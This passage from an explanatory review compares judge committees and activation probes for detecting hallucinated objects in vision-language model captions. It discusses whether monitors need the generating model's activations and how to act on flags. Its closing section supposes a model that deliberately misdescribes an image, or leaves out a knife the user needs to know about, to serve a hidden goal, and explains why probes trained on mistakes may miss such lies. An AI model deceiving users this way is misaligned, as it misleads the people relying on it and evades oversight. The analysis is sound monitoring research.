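The probes score within the range of the single judges but below the committee. Ehsan and colleagues chose the two-vote rule on this test set, which may slightly favour the committee, but the committee also ranked first in French, Italian and Chinese in the competition's hidden test. Adding the probes to the committee did not help because they made many of the same mistakes as the judges. Doubling the size of the reading model again made little difference.

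The committee needs five passes through large VLMs, while a probe needs one pass through a small VLM and a light classifier. A probe on the generating model would require even less additional computation, because the model already computes the signals. But it might be less accurate, since Ehsan and colleagues instructed Qwen3-VL to look for hallucinations, and a model writing a caption has no such instruction.

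The other teams' results varied with the details of their methods. In the English ranking, which also required systems to identify the type of error correctly, a system that began with a committee of judges came first with 0.433. Team champ, which used probes on Gemma-4-31B and in some versions fine-tuned a VLM, scored 0.372. A linear probe on an unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.245, slightly less than a text classifier that never received the picture (0.267). A judge built on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.301. The margins of error are wide enough that the first-placed system could plausibly have ranked as low as tenth.

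Systems earn part of even their low scores by marking nothing. A system that never flags anything scores 0.155 in English, because annotators marked no errors in some answers. Vázquez and colleagues found that systems left 30.7% to 46.0% of the answers unmarked, depending on the language, while annotators left only 15.5% to 25.5% unmarked. Disagreement among annotators also limits the scores. Ehsan and colleagues found that at least 80% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of the three annotators.

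Judges did better overall in the competition, which covers many kinds of error in long answers. On the narrower task of detecting objects in LLaVA's captions that aren't in the image, the verify probes beat a 122B judge, though they had the advantage of being trained on similar labels.

### Does a monitor need the generating model's activations?

The probes by Ehsan and colleagues worked without the activations (internal signals) of the models that wrote most of the answers. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much a monitor gains from the activations of the model that wrote the answer. They gave language models text-only stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. The prompt also included a hint about the answer the user preferred, and the monitor had to predict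 whether the hint had changed the model's answer.

Oldfield and colleagues compared four versions of a monitor, each trained separately. One used the activations from the original conversation. The other three used activations that the same model computed for an altered conversation: a paraphrase, the same text packed into one message, or the original with an added system prompt. The version that used the original activations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across the four models tested. The best of the other three scored at most 0.014 lower, but paraphrasing reduced the AUROC to between 0.87 and 0.91.

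The original activations helped more when paraphrasing changed the answer the model would have given without the hint. The correct label then depends on how the model responds to the exact wording, so a monitor has more to gain from the original run.

This result applies only loosely to object hallucination. Oldfield and colleagues did not test outside models, and they studied whether a hint changed an answer, which is a fact about the model. The presence of a fork in a picture is a fact about the picture, so a different VLM can check it as well as the VLM that wrote the caption, provided its image encoder captures enough detail. The generating model's activations should therefore matter even less for object hallucinations than they did in this study.

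The available evidence supports using one model to check another's answers. When Mickus and colleagues used LLaVA-NeXT as the reading model, the detector's F1 score was 0.212 on LLaVA-NeXT's own answers and 0.221 on Qwen3-VL's. It was slightly lower on answers from the other three VLMs. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes for five text-only models also detected errors in the other models' outputs, and that probes on larger models did better. In the small study by Gupta and Buscaldi, an outside model also detected errors about as well as the generating model.

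Developers can read the activations of their own models, and anyone with enough hardware can do so for open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded. Customers of a closed model cannot, but they can give the picture and the finished caption to an open VLM and run a probe on that VLM, or they can use a judge. Both options take at least one extra pass through another model, and customers still cannot use the closed model's own signals to stop an answer before it appears.

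### Acting on a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to send the mention to a person for review. Reviewers can save time by starting with cases that several detectors flag. When one of the committee's five judges flagged a character, an average of 0.45 of the three human annotators had marked it, compared with 2.07 when all five judges flagged it.

A system can also recheck the image whenever the detector flags a mention. In the illustrative case with 50 hallucinations, it could prompt a VLM with "Is there a fork in this image?" for the 230 flagged mentions instead of all 1,000. If the second check also caught 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 20% of faithful mentions, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, 32 correct and 38 false alarms would remain. The share of alarms that are correct would rise from 17% to 46%, but the system would miss eight more hallucinations.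 Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

The masking step in CADMP is also a second check on a word. It covers the most attended 30% of the picture with gray and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same word. If "fork" stays just as likely, the word probably came from the surrounding text. On LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions, adding this step raised AUROC only from 0.857 to 0.874. The step has a clear weakness with misread objects, because hiding a spoon that the model mistook for a fork would also make "fork" less likely, and the mention would look faithful. In the masking experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues, covering part of the picture made about two thirds of hallucinated objects disappear. Asking the model directly about the object avoids this problem, though the model may misread the spoon again.

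The third option is to abstain. HALP, the probe by Kogilathota and colleagues, gives a risk score before the VLM writes anything, so a system could decline a risky question or pass it to a person. However, 43% of HALP's alarms for Gemma-3-12B were false, so the system would also decline many questions that the model would have answered acceptably. Abstaining also withholds the whole answer, even when only one word would have been wrong.

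False alarms matter even more when corrections are automatic, as in the tests with HaloProbe and Role-Break. Deleting every flagged mention in the illustrative case with 50 hallucinations would remove 40 hallucinated objects and 190 real ones.

### Why this is weak evidence about deception

Some people hope that activation monitors could catch a model that deliberately misleads people, including when nothing in its text reveals the deception. Success at detecting hallucinated objects is weak evidence that they can.

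Suppose two captions mention a fork that isn't in the picture. In one case, the VLM mistook a spoon for a fork. In the other, its hidden states correctly represent a spoon, but it writes "fork" because a false description serves some goal. CHAIR gives both mentions the same label, so training a probe on these labels doesn't train it to distinguish the two cases. Ordinary captions also probably contain few examples of the second kind, if any.

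Deliberate lies may also lack the patterns that help detect mistakes. Many hallucinated objects come late in a caption, follow from common word associations or have a low output probability. A model that misleads deliberately could name the fork in its first sentence, with high confidence and close attention to the spoon. It could also mislead without naming any absent object, for example by leaving out a knife the user needs to know about.

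A probe trained on mistakes could fail on lies, since probes for truth have failed after smaller changes. Dubanowska and colleagues cite work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a direction that separated true from false answers in a dataset did not separate a model's own right and wrong answers to the same questions.

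Deception may also be much rarer than hallucination. If one statement in 1,000 were deceptive, a detector that caught 80% of deceptive statements and wrongly flagged 20% of the others would raise about 250 false alarms for every correct one.

A direct test would need cases in which a model misdescribes objects in a picture that researchers know it can identify, for example because they told it to lie. The researchers could test whether a probe separates these lies from true statements and from honest mistakes about the same objects. Even a probe that passed this test might not work on a model that deceives without being told to.
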